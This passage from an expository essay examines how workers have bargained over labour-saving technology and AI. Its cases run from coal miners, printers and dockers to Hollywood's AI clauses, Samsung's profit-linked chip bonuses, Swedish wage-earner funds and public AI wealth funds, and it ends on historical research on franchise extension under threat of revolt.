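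Bad management made the fund's problems worse. Tony Boyle, a later union president who also chaired the fund, left between $14 million and $75 million of its money in accounts that paid no interest, at a bank the union controlled. In 1971 a federal judge ordered that new trustees be appointed. *Serving the union* (Mulcahy, 1988) describes how the operators ended the fund's medical programme in 1977–78 and moved working miners to private insurance. Congress had to rescue the main pension plan in 2019.

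Miners who lost their jobs to the machines were among the first to lose the benefits meant to compensate for the machines. A fund can outlast the jobs that paid for it, but only if the people it serves have some control over it and its income does not depend on one industry's sales.

### Printers who held out

Newspaper printers resisted for longer. Setting metal type took skilled men, and a newspaper that missed a day could never sell that day's copies. New York's printers struck for 114 days in 1962–63, shut down the city's main papers and won limits on automatic typesetting. The city had seven general daily papers before the strike and three by 1967. The long strike hurt the papers, as did television and the move to the suburbs.

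By 1974 computers could do most of the printers' work, and the union settled. The *New York Times* and the *Daily News* could automate as they liked, and in return about 1,800 printers got jobs for life. Resistance had delayed the machines by about a decade and won security for the last generation of printers, but the trade died out because the papers did not need to train anyone new.

London's newspaper printers fared worse. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his four national newspapers to a new plant at Wapping, where journalists typed their articles directly into computers and members of the electricians' union helped run the equipment. He dismissed about 5,500 workers who had gone on strike, and the strike collapsed a year later. The printers could no longer stop the papers from being published, so they had almost no power to bargain over the new machines.

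### The East Coast docks, 2024–2030

A union can demand a good deal for accepting machines only while its members control a step the employer still needs. Dockers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts still had that control in October 2024, when they closed 36 ports for three days. They won a 62% rise over six years, which takes top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The two sides did not settle the dispute over machines until January 2025. The dockers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association (2025), reports that nearly 99% of those voting approved the contract, which runs to 30 September 2030.

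The contract bans equipment that works with no human involvement but allows semi-automated cranes. Employers must add one job for each of these cranes, including those already in place. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that, even with the added job, these cranes need fewer workers than ordinary ones, and that in New Jersey the new jobs are in maintenance. The Port of Virginia has 116 semi-automated cranes and plans 36 more, which would mean 152 added jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*, reports that if the two sides cannot agree on a new technology, the question goes to arbitration. The union therefore has a firm veto only over full automation.

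During the talks, the union had warned that employers wanted semi-automated cranes now so that they could automate fully later. The contract does not remove that danger, because the cranes will probably need less human help by the time the ban expires in 2030, and the dockers will then have less bargaining power.

Contracts on the West Coast already allow automated terminals, so ports there offer some evidence of what comes next. The Journal of Commerce reported that Harold Daggett, the East Coast union's president, showed a video with the claim that automation had eliminated some 600 dockers' jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Maersk, whose terminal appeared in the video, answered with its own headcount. But growing trade may keep a terminal's headcount from falling, so the figure doesn't show how many people would have worked there without the machines.

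A very small group can control a necessary step. About 250 watchmen, roughly 2% of the union's workforce at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, check trucks and workers at the terminal gates. In November 2026 they threatened to strike, and the other dockers were expected to honour their picket lines. That put at risk terminals handling more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The cargo included equipment for AI data centres. The employers reached a tentative deal on the day of the strike deadline, according to The Maritime Executive's *LA/Long Beach Terminals Reach Deal With Union Watchmen to Avoid Strike* (2026). Software could probably do some of the gate checks, so much of the watchmen's strength came from the other dockers' willingness to stop work with them.

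### Hollywood

The best-known contracts on generative AI came from two strikes in 2023. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days from 2 May, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days from 14 July. Pay from streaming mattered at least as much as AI in both disputes.

The writers did not ask for a ban on AI, and their contract lets studios use it but not to lower a writer's fee or credit. If a studio hands over a script that AI has drafted, the writer gets paid as though no draft existed. The studio must say that the material came from AI, and it cannot make a writer use AI. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's permission. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on the writers' old scripts, and the union reserved its right to object.

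The actors' contract covers digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. A studio needs the actor's consent to use one. If it made the replica while employing the actor, it must generally pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. The studio does not need consent to use a wholly synthetic performer, which does not copy any recognisable person, but it must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

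Both agreements therefore work mainly by making AI less useful as a cheap substitute, which lowers the employer's fallback in the bargaining formula. The unions had the leverage to win this because in 2023 AI could not write a usable film or act in one. The studios also had a legal reason to keep human writers, since American law gives no copyright to works made entirely by a machine. The legal need for writers may last longer than the technical one, although a studio could meet it with fewer writers.

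Employment has fallen since. The Writers Guild counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. AI probably explains little of the drop, because the strike took months out of that season and studios were cutting back after years of heavy spending on streaming. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many shows, but this protects jobs only on shows that studios make. Both agreements expired in 2026 and, as on the docks, the unions had to negotiate again after the technology, in this case AI, had improved.

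### How many workers have such a contract

Agreements like these are still uncommon. Eurofound, the European Union agency that studies working conditions, reported that 20% of the services unions surveyed had an agreement on AI. Conditions for such agreements are more favourable in Europe than in the United States, because collective agreements cover far more people there. Most American workers have no collective agreement that could include a clause on AI.

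Many of the existing clauses require little of the employer. In 2026 more than 6,100 staff at the University of Toronto came close to striking over job security, after the university said it would save $20 million partly by not replacing people who left. They won more job protection and a "letter of intent" on AI, which one of the union's negotiators called "the first point on the board". *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that the letter recognises the need to protect staff data, keep human judgement in employment decisions, offer training and monitor AI's effects on administrative work. It does not stop the university from using AI to do that work.

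The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, says that American unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against losing jobs to AI. It recommends that Congress make organising easier by passing the PRO Act. That would help more workers get a contract, but its terms on AI would still depend on how badly the employer needed those workers.

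### Unions on opposite sides

Building data centres has divided American unions because some members are paid to build the technology that may replace others. The electricians' and plumbers' unions have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a partnership to fight bans on new data centres (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*). The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human safety operator in every robotaxi and self-driving truck. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has members on both sides and is pressing states to restrict how employers use AI.

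The dispute over AI has reached Congress. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a pause on building data centres until federal safeguards are in place. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants back the bill. Some union leaders who have embraced AI face opposition from their own members.

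Each union is acting sensibly for its members. Building a data centre gives electricians work now, whereas drivers and nurses get nothing from its construction and may face the software that runs in it. "One loses, the other might gain", Arthur Wheaton, a labour specialist at Cornell University, told Bomey.

The split weakens the unions because the workers with the most power to delay AI are often not the ones it threatens. AI companies cannot yet do without electricians, and they are in a hurry. If the building unions made their consent depend on terms for other workers, such as a fund for people who lose their jobs, they could probably win something for those workers. But their own members would lose pay during any delay, and American law largely bans striking one employer to put pressure on another.

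The dockers of 1960 at least belonged to the same union as many of the men who lost out, and the two groups could argue about the deal before a vote. Office workers have no vote on the agreements the electricians sign. The electricians' leverage will also fade once the companies have built most of the data centres they need.

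## Claiming profits and ownership

The dockers and miners received wages, guaranteed hours and welfare funds in return for accepting new machines. Other workers have asked for a share of the profits or of the company. A wage depends on how much the employer would lose without the worker, whereas a profit share rises with the owner's earnings, even if they come mostly from machines, so it can grow while the labour share falls.

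In the earlier example, AI cut the daily wage from $80 to $65 and left the employer with $135. A right to 10% of that $135 would pay the worker another $13.50, and a right to about 11% would bring the worker's total back to $80. If AI improved again and the employer kept $160, the same 10% would pay $16.

A claim on profits helps only the people who hold it. An employee's profit bonus ends with the job, but a dismissed worker keeps their shares, and a public fund can pay people who never worked for the company. Workers need leverage to win a share of profit, just as they do to win a pay rise.

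### Samsung's chip workers

Samsung Electronics, South Korea's largest company, makes phones, televisions and home appliances as well as computer chips. DW reports that Samsung and its rival SK Hynix make about two thirds of the world's memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge numbers. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung's chip division earned 53.7 trillion won of the company's 57.2 trillion won ($38 billion) operating profit, according to Engadget's *Samsung faces strike from nearly 48,000 union workers*.

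Samsung had kept unions out for most of its 88 years. Its largest union, the Trans-Company Union, grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to 76,000 in April 2026, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). SK Hynix had given Samsung's workers a reason to join by agreeing in 2025 to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses and remove the limit on what each person could receive. Samsung still capped bonuses at half a year's salary.

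The Samsung union demanded 15% of operating profit and an end to the cap. The company called its terms "unacceptable", and the unions planned an 18-day strike from 21 May, which they said would cost Samsung more than 1 trillion won a day. Customers had few other suppliers. Samsung also accounts for about a quarter of the country's exports, so the government wanted a settlement too. The labour minister joined the talks directly, which JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) describes as highly unusual, and the two sides agreed terms hours before the strike:

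- Samsung puts about 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit into a special bonus, with no cap on individual payments.
- It pays this bonus in its own shares, for at least ten years.
- It pays only if the division earns more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028, and more than 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035.
- The ordinary bonus continues, with its cap.

A memory-chip worker with a base salary of 80 million won could expect about 626 million won ($416,000) for 2026, mostly in shares, according to a union source cited in Reuters' *Samsung shares soar as strike averted* (2026). JPMorgan estimated that Samsung's total performance pay for the year would come to 12% of operating profit, according to Jin and Yang. On 27 May the unions announced that 74% of the 62,616 members who voted had approved the deal, and Samsung's share price rose 6% that day, according to Reuters'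 *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (2026).

### The workers who were left out

Memory-chip staff stood to receive an average of about 567 million won, while staff who make phones, televisions and appliances got about 6 million won in shares. Their unions argued that profits from phones and appliances had paid for investment in chips and kept the company steady when chips did badly. The chip division's loss of almost 15 trillion won in 2023 supports this argument, although chips had sustained the company in earlier booms.

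The deal won 80.6% of the vote in the Trans-Company Union, whose members are mostly chip workers, but 21.1% in the National Samsung Electronics Union, which has more members from other divisions. A third union, Donghaeng, had left the joint bargaining team and so took no part in the official ballot. In its own poll, members rejected the deal by 8,909 to 47.

About 18,000 people then left the Trans-Company Union. By 4 June it had 58,270 members, fewer than the 64,440 it needed to represent a majority of Samsung's staff, so it lost that status after barely six weeks. Many device workers joined Donghaeng, which had 28,569 members by mid-July, about 55% of the device division's workforce, according to South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers* (2026). The article calls Donghaeng the Samsung Electronics Company Union.

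Donghaeng asked a court in Suwon to suspend the agreement, and the court refused on 23 June. The judges doubted that a union which had left the joint team still had a participant's rights at the time of the vote (박, 2026, *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효*). In August Donghaeng complained to the regional labour commission that the Trans-Company Union had failed in its duty to represent all workers fairly.

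The dispute was still unresolved in December. The National Samsung Electronics Union voted by more than 96% to reject the bonus clause and plans to seek an order blocking payment. It may have a better case than Donghaeng because it stayed in the joint team. All the union's delegates from the chip division resigned in protest. The Trans-Company Union says the agreement stands, and bargaining for 2027 has begun.

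### What chip workers will receive, and when

Samsung told chip staff on 7 October that it would pay the bonus in late March or early April 2027, after a vote at the annual shareholders' meeting. Jie (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to pay chip division special bonus in spring 2027*, reports that 40% of the pool goes to the whole division and 60% to its business units according to their performance. The estimates below for chip staff assume that Samsung earns about 370 trillion won in 2026.

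| Group | Estimated bonus (won) | In years of an 80 million won salary |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 750 million | 9.4 |
| Staff shared across the chip division | 530 million | 6.6 |
| Other chip units | 240 million | 3.0 |
| Phones, televisions and appliances (May agreement) | 6 million | 0.08 |

The chip estimates come from 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성 반도체 성과급, 이제 '주총' 관문 통과해야*, which also sets out the conditions. Workers may sell a third of the shares at once, another third after a year and the rest after two. Under a law amended in March 2026, Samsung needs its shareholders' approval to pay staff in shares it holds. The published rules give no alternative if shareholders refuse, whereas the head of SK Hynix has promised to pay in cash if its shareholders do.

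*삼성전자 반도체 특별성과급 내년 3월말께 지급…세금 49.5%* (김, 2026) reports that Samsung will withhold tax at 49.5%. A worker awarded a bonus of 750 million won would therefore receive about 379 million won in shares and could sell about 126 million won of them immediately.

Shareholders are still getting much more than the workers. The chip workers' pool could hardly exceed 39 trillion won on profits of 370 trillion. Samsung expects to return between 90 trillion and 110 trillion won to shareholders this year, according to *Samsung Electronics plans record shareholder return of up to $79.6 bil* (Lee, 2026).

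### The demand spreads

SK Hynix expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won in 2026. Its bonus pool, 10% of that profit, would give about 35,000 employees roughly 700 million won each (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). Management had promised cash but then wanted to pay 60% in shares. Union members rejected this by 25 votes out of about 15,000 in August, and in September 57% accepted an even split between cash and shares. The scheme is due to run until 2034 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). Some workers formed a new union in protest at the change, and some shareholders sued the chief executive for agreeing to the bonuses without their approval.

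Workers elsewhere made similar claims, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026; the figure is in Singapore dollars). In June, staff at Kakao, which runs the country's largest messaging service, held their first strike, demanding up to 15% of operating profit. In July, assembly workers at Hyundai Motor held a three-day partial strike, seeking up to 30% of consolidated profit. Unions at the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the telecoms company LG Uplus also asked for at least 30% of operating profit.

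The Hyundai workers also wanted control over new technology. Unions at Hyundai and its affiliate Kia wanted job guarantees before the companies brought in Atlas, a humanoid robot. The Hyundai union said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". Like the dockers of 1960, they were bargaining while they could still keep the machines out.

Most companies cannot pay on the chipmakers' scale, and the government opposes the trend towards profit-linked bonuses. President Lee Jae Myung said in July that disputes over reserving a percentage of operating profit for bonuses should not count as labour disputes. Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan wants such bonuses to need shareholder approval, because shareholders bear the risk. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions answered that negotiating how to share "the fruits of their labor" is one of a union's most basic tasks. *Profit-linked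 bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz* (Nam, 2026) expects the proposed rules to keep the chipmakers' bonuses from becoming the norm.

The objection that these deals reward a lucky few is largely correct. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix together employ about 110,000 people, about 0.4% of employed Koreans. Their skill and effort matter, but the size of the bonus depends mostly on the price of memory chips. A Samsung phone engineer worked no less hard in 2026, and a subcontractor's cleaner has no claim to the bonus.

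### Too much riding on one company

A worker whose pay and savings both depend on one company can lose both at once. In 1994, United Airlines employees accepted large pay cuts in exchange for 55% of the company's shares and three seats on its board. United went bankrupt in December 2002, and the shares that workers had received in return for years of lower pay became almost worthless.

Samsung's chip workers face less risk because they receive the shares on top of their salaries. Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays Bank, told Bloomberg that such deals are almost "a free option for the workers", who share in the profits of good years while labour law protects them from dismissal in bad ones. This is fair for existing jobs, but it overstates the protection, since SK Hynix may now defer up to 3% of wages when it makes a loss, and Samsung's special bonus would have paid nothing in 2023.

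Spreading the claim over many companies reduces the risk and reaches workers outside the most profitable firms. In the 1970s, Swedish unions designed a plan to do this.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish unions bargained nationally for equal pay for similar work, however profitable the employer was. Workers in the most profitable companies therefore claimed less than they could have won, and the owners kept the difference. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, the main federation of blue-collar unions, proposed a way to recover that money without widening pay gaps.

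Under his plan, larger companies would issue new shares each year worth 20% of their profits and give them to funds that the unions controlled. The money itself would stay in the business. Individual workers would receive no shares or cash, and the funds would spend part of their dividends on things such as training and research. The unions' holding would grow every year, so they would own most of a company after:

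**years to a majority = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + 0.2 × rate of profit)**

The formula assumes that the new shares sell at the value of the capital behind them. Unions would gain majority ownership sooner in more profitable companies, after 35 years in one earning 10% a year on its capital and after about 18 in one earning 20%.

LO adopted the plan in 1976. Business owners fought it as a gradual takeover, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. The Social Democrats, who depended on LO but had never been keen on the plan, passed a much weaker law that December. The law set up five regional funds, which used money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge to buy shares on the open market. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds ended in 1990. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished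 the funds, and much of the money went to research foundations.

Owners resisted the original plan fiercely because it would have transferred real control. But ordinary workers had little reason to defend it, because nobody would have received a payment. An employee of an average company could see union officials gaining power while their own income stayed the same.

### Seats on the board

German workers have had some control without ownership. Since 1976, employees of companies with more than 2,000 staff have elected half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees managers. The shareholders' side normally supplies the chair, who has a casting vote. In some smaller companies, the law lets employees elect a third of the board.

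Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested the effect of the one-third rule in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, nearly all stock corporations, however small, had to give workers a third of the board seats. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for existing ones. The economists compared companies founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after. They also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to account for other differences between older and younger firms.

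Companies with worker directors invested more and outsourced less than comparable firms. They did not pay higher wages or share more of their profits with staff, and they were not clearly more or less profitable. Because they had more capital for each worker, a larger share of their income went to capital. On this evidence, a minority of board seats may give workers influence over how a company invests, but it does not raise their share of the company's income.

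The result comes mainly from smaller companies, and giving workers half the board seats might have a larger effect than giving them a third. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that the stock market valued companies with equal worker representation about 31% lower than those with one-third representation. Investors may have feared that workers would claim more of the profit, but the two groups also differed in size and industry.

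### Would owners invest less?

Critics of profit claims warn that owners will take their capital elsewhere. In the earlier hold-up example, a union that could claim half of a machine's extra output made the machine unprofitable to buy. A claim on 10.5% of the $20 a day left after paying for the machine takes only $2.10, so the employer still buys it. Real schemes come close to this because operating profit deducts the wear on machines. But it does not deduct the return that investors require, so a claim on it could discourage employers from buying machines that are barely profitable.

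The best evidence comes from France, which since 1967 has required larger firms to share part of their high profits with employees. In 1991 it extended the rule from firms with more than 100 employees to those with more than 50. David Sraer, David Thesmar and Elio Nimier-David compared newly covered firms with others and found that labour's share of income rose by 1.8 percentage points in the newly covered firms. Investment and productivity did not change, and most of the gain went to less skilled workers. Before the reform, many firms had stayed just under 100 employees to avoid the rule.

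A modest profit share that applies to every large firm in a country therefore seems unlikely to drive capital away. Meidner's plan would have been a much harder test, because it threatened owners with losing their companies. Some rich Swedish families moved abroad in those years, but high taxes also gave them reason to leave. The funds that Parliament created were too small to show what the original plan would have done.

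### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays every eligible resident a yearly share of its oil wealth, including children and people without jobs. These payments did not come from labour struggle. The state owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, where companies found a giant oil field in 1968. In 1969 it raised $900 million by selling drilling rights, and it spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund.

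Jay Hammond, the Republican governor, wanted the fund to pay dividends so that residents would have a reason to stop politicians from raiding it. His first plan paid long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. The state paid everyone $1,000 instead. The fund invests across many companies and countries, so residents do not depend on the fortunes of one firm.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose combined employment had previously matched Alaska's. They found that the dividend did not reduce the share of people in work, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' local spending created jobs, which would make up for anyone who chose to work less.

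Hammond's strategy only partly worked. The fund has survived, but in 2016 a later governor cut the dividend by about half when oil revenue fell. The next year, the state supreme court ruled that legislators could decide the amount annually. The dividend in 2025 was $1,000, the same as in 1982, but it bought less than a third as much.

### A public share of AI

Several recent proposals would extend Alaska's idea to AI. The companies that build the technology have made some of them.

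| Who proposed it | When | What | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae Myung, then South Korea's opposition leader | March 2025 | The public would own part of a future Korean company like Nvidia, the AI chip designer | 30% |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | National wealth funds with stakes in AI, among options for severe disruption | None given |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | A public wealth fund giving every citizen a stake in growth from AI | None given |

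OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more specific in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He suggested that large companies hand over 2.5% of their value each year in shares, alongside a similar levy on land. He guessed that this could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. In the 2025 and 2026 company documents, neither firm commits to giving up a fixed part of its own shares.

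Senator Bernie Sanders's 2019 plan would instead have required large companies to give their employees 2% of their shares each year until the workers held 20%, and to let them elect 45% of the board. It would have covered many more people than the Samsung agreement. But if AI companies employ few people, most of their profit would still go to outside shareholders, and workers whom AI displaced from other firms would get none of it.

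A public fund could reach those workers, but it would first have to acquire the shares. Alaska could claim a royalty because it owned the oil, whereas private investors own the AI companies. Governments can buy shares at the market price, take them as a tax or ask for them in return for something a company needs. The US government did the last of these with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, converting grants and other promised support worth $8.9 billion into about 10% of the company. The Treasury benefits if the shares rise, but Americans receive no dividends from them.

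The fund would also have to be very large. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, a fund worth $1 trillion would give each of about 340 million Americans roughly $118. Matching Alaska's $1,000 would take about $8.5 trillion.

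## The vote, the fear of revolt and the welfare state

A government can take a share of the profits from AI by taxing the companies, without owning them. Whether it does so depends largely on who can vote and on what those in power fear will happen if they refuse. In the early nineteenth century, few Europeans could vote and governments spent little on the poor. By the middle of the twentieth century, most adults in Western Europe could vote, and their governments paid for schools, pensions and sickness benefits.

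The vote redistributes income by simple arithmetic. Suppose a government taxes all incomes at the same rate and shares the money out equally. Each person's yearly gain is:

**gain = tax rate × (average income − own income)**

If the average income is £100 and most people earn £50, a 40% tax shared out equally leaves each of them £20 better off, while someone on £550 loses £180. A majority gains whenever the typical voter earns less than the average. The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard used this reasoning in 1981 to argue that giving the vote to poorer people raises taxes and transfers.

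Rich people in Victorian Britain already understood this. In the 1860s Lord Elcho, a Liberal who opposed electoral reform, warned that democracy would enable "the poor to tax the rich". Yet a Parliament of rich men extended the vote several times.

### Why a promise of money was not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich gave up power because they feared a revolution and could not prevent it more cheaply. Their model has five steps:

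1. A rich minority sets the taxes. The poor majority cannot vote but can revolt.
2. A revolt would win the poor the country's wealth but destroy much of it. The poor are usually too divided to attempt one, but a slump or a war occasionally brings them together. The chance of this in any year is q.
3. When it happens, the rich can do nothing, pay transfers or extend the vote. The poor then decide whether to revolt.
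4. If the rich keep power, they stop paying once the danger has passed.
5. If the poor have the vote, they set the tax themselves, so the transfers continue.

Take the incomes above, with nine people in ten poor. Suppose 40% is the highest workable tax, because at higher rates the rich would move their wealth out of reach. A poor person then has £50 a year without transfers and £70 with them. Suppose a revolution would leave each poor person with £60 a year, and that people value each year's income at 90% of the year before. The value of transfers from a government that the rich still control, expressed as a steady yearly income, is:

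**0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × [70q + 50(1 − q)] = 52 + 18q**

The first term is income this year, when the rich fear revolt and pay. The second is average income in later years, when they pay only if the threat has returned.

| What the rich do | Yearly value to a poor person |
|---|---|
| Concede nothing | £50.00 |
| Pay transfers, with unrest returning one year in five | £55.60 |
| Refuse, and face a revolution | £60.00 |
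| Pay transfers, with unrest returning three years in five | £62.80 |
| Extend the vote | £70.00 |

If unrest is rare, the poor prefer revolution to promised transfers, because they expect the rich to break the promise. So the rich extend the vote, which leaves each rich person with £370 a year instead of nothing. In this example, transfers alone prevent a revolution only if the chance of unrest, q, is at least 44%. If the poor earned £40 and the average stayed at £100, q would have to be at least 81%. Greater inequality therefore makes it harder for the rich to prevent a revolution without giving up power.

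The model also implies that a well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote. If workers can threaten the rich every year, the rich have to keep redistributing income, so workers can believe a promise of redistribution even without having the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance in the 1880s under Bismarck while an elite still controlled the government.

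The model assumes that every revolution succeeds and that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. The second assumption often fails. France gave all men the vote after the 1848 revolution and took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Southern US states later disenfranchised most Black men.

### Britain from Peterloo to equal suffrage

The British authorities first responded to mass protest with force. At Peterloo in August 1819, magistrates sent in cavalry, who killed at least 15 protesters and injured hundreds. Parliament then restricted public meetings and taxed cheap political newspapers, and reformers made little progress for a decade.

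The next opportunity came in November 1830, during the Swing riots, when the Whigs took office. Their leaders had long wanted limited reform. The new prime minister, Earl Grey, opposed votes for all men and said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His bill passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831. He called an election and won a clear majority, but the House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. Grey resigned in May 1832, and protests spread through the industrial towns. The king then promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill, and the opposition gave way.

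The Reform Act moved seats from nearly empty boroughs to the growing cities and gave the vote to better-off householders. The electorate rose from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The labourers who had rioted in 1830 did not get the vote. This fits the model poorly, because in the model extending the franchise reassures the poor only if they become the majority of voters. Two years later the new Parliament made poor relief much harsher. The Act is easier to explain as an attempt to separate the middle class from the radicals.

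Workers responded with Chartism, the largest British protest movement of the century. The People's Charter of 1838 demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot, constituencies of equal size, yearly elections, pay for members of Parliament, and an end to the property requirement for members. About 1.3 million people signed the first petition in 1839 and more than 3 million signed the second in 1842. The Commons rejected the first by 235 votes to 46 and the second by 287 to 49. In November 1839, soldiers at Newport in Wales fired on armed Chartists and killed about 20. A third petition failed in 1848.

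Parliament extended the vote in 1867, after much smaller protests. A slump had caused hardship, reformers had founded a national league, and a crowd had fought the police in Hyde Park in July 1866. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat a cautious Liberal bill, then passed a bolder one. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and workers became the majority of voters in the towns. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and roughly doubled the electorate again in 1884. It gave the vote to all men and most women over 30 in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928.

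Fear of revolt does not fully explain this sequence, since the Chartists were more numerous than the Hyde Park crowd and won nothing at the time. Party rivalry is another possible explanation, since Disraeli may have hoped that the new voters would support his party. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the party lost the next election, and that his reform enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns, where the party was weak, but by only 45% in the counties. The lost election is weak evidence, since Disraeli could have misjudged the voters, but the second point is stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that changing attitudes explain votes for women better than any threat of revolution.

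### What new voters did with the vote

Workers gained more after 1867 than after 1832. The law on strikes and unions changed in the 1870s. Parliament began to provide schools throughout the country in 1870, and the share of ten-year-olds enrolled rose from 40% that year to 100% in 1900. The Liberal governments of 1906–14 introduced old-age pensions and insurance against sickness and unemployment. Taxes rose from 8.1% of national product in 1867 to 18.8% in 1927, partly because of the First World War.

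Acemoglu and Robinson also link the vote to falling inequality. They cite estimates that the Gini coefficient for England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871 and fell to 0.443 in 1901, but other historians have challenged these figures. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013) compared many countries before and after they became democracies. Tax revenue rose as a share of GDP, but inequality did not reliably fall. This may be because the rich still influence elected governments and middle-income voters vote for spending that benefits themselves.

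### Did fear change votes in 1831?

Politicians who warned of revolution may have feared it, or they may have been trying to win support for a reform they already wanted. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, therefore compared places that had seen more and less unrest. The Swing riots happened almost entirely between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a vote on Grey's bill. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the share of seats that reformers (Whigs and a few Radicals) won in each constituency, adjusting for earlier elections and local conditions.

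Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. On that estimate, the riots alone would have raised the average share from 42.9% to 48.1%, nearly two fifths of the actual rise to 56.6%. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect.

The riots might have broken out in places that were already turning towards reform. Three checks count against this:

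- The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in the 1830 election, before most of them had happened.
- When the economists matched constituencies that had two or more riots nearby with similar ones that had at most one, the riots appeared to add 11 to 16 points.
- The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent. Using travel time from there to predict where they would occur also gave a larger effect than the main estimate.

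These results are good evidence that riots changed how people with the vote used it. But they do not show that fear of revolution was the reason, since some voters may have blamed the old government for the disorder. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck also studied how members of Parliament voted on the bill. They found some popular support for reform, and little evidence that economic modernisation explained it.

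### Revolutions abroad

Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory across Europe between 1820 and 1938. Because unrest at home may share a cause with reform, they measured the threat of revolution in each country by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Governments extended the vote more after revolutions nearby. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, summarises this research along with the British study and one on Africa. In the African study, droughts led to riots, which raised the chance of a move towards democracy by 16.7 percentage points, according to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015).

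A revolution in a neighbouring country may also spread democratic ideas or disrupt trade, and a drought can weaken a government without causing a riot. Each study's results could therefore have other explanations, but the studies use very different methods and support the same conclusion.

### Social policy after the Russian Revolution

Fear can also produce social policy directly. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen studied what happened after the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in 1917. In January 1919 the Bolsheviks invited radical workers' groups from 27 other countries, but not moderate socialists, to found the Communist International, or Comintern. Rasmussen and Knutsen treat an invitation as a sign that a country's elite had reason to fear revolution.

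By 1925 the legal working week had fallen by about 10 hours more in invited countries than in others, after adjusting for national income, population and the extent of the franchise. The data record a 72-hour week for countries without a law, so a country's first 48-hour law appears as a 24-hour cut. The average effect would be about 10 hours if the threat had led about four in ten invited countries to pass such a law. Britain and the United States were both invited but had passed no such law by then. Invited countries also paid sickness benefits for 16 to 28 weeks longer and unemployment benefits for six to eight weeks longer.

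Rasmussen and Knutsen also report weaker results in *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive*. When they used attendance at the Comintern's first congress as the measure and adjusted for union density, the effect on hours shrank to 3.4 and was no longer statistically significant, though they had that information for only 25 countries. Strong unions may have won shorter hours without making anyone fear revolution. A new international labour organisation also adopted a standard 48-hour week in 1919.

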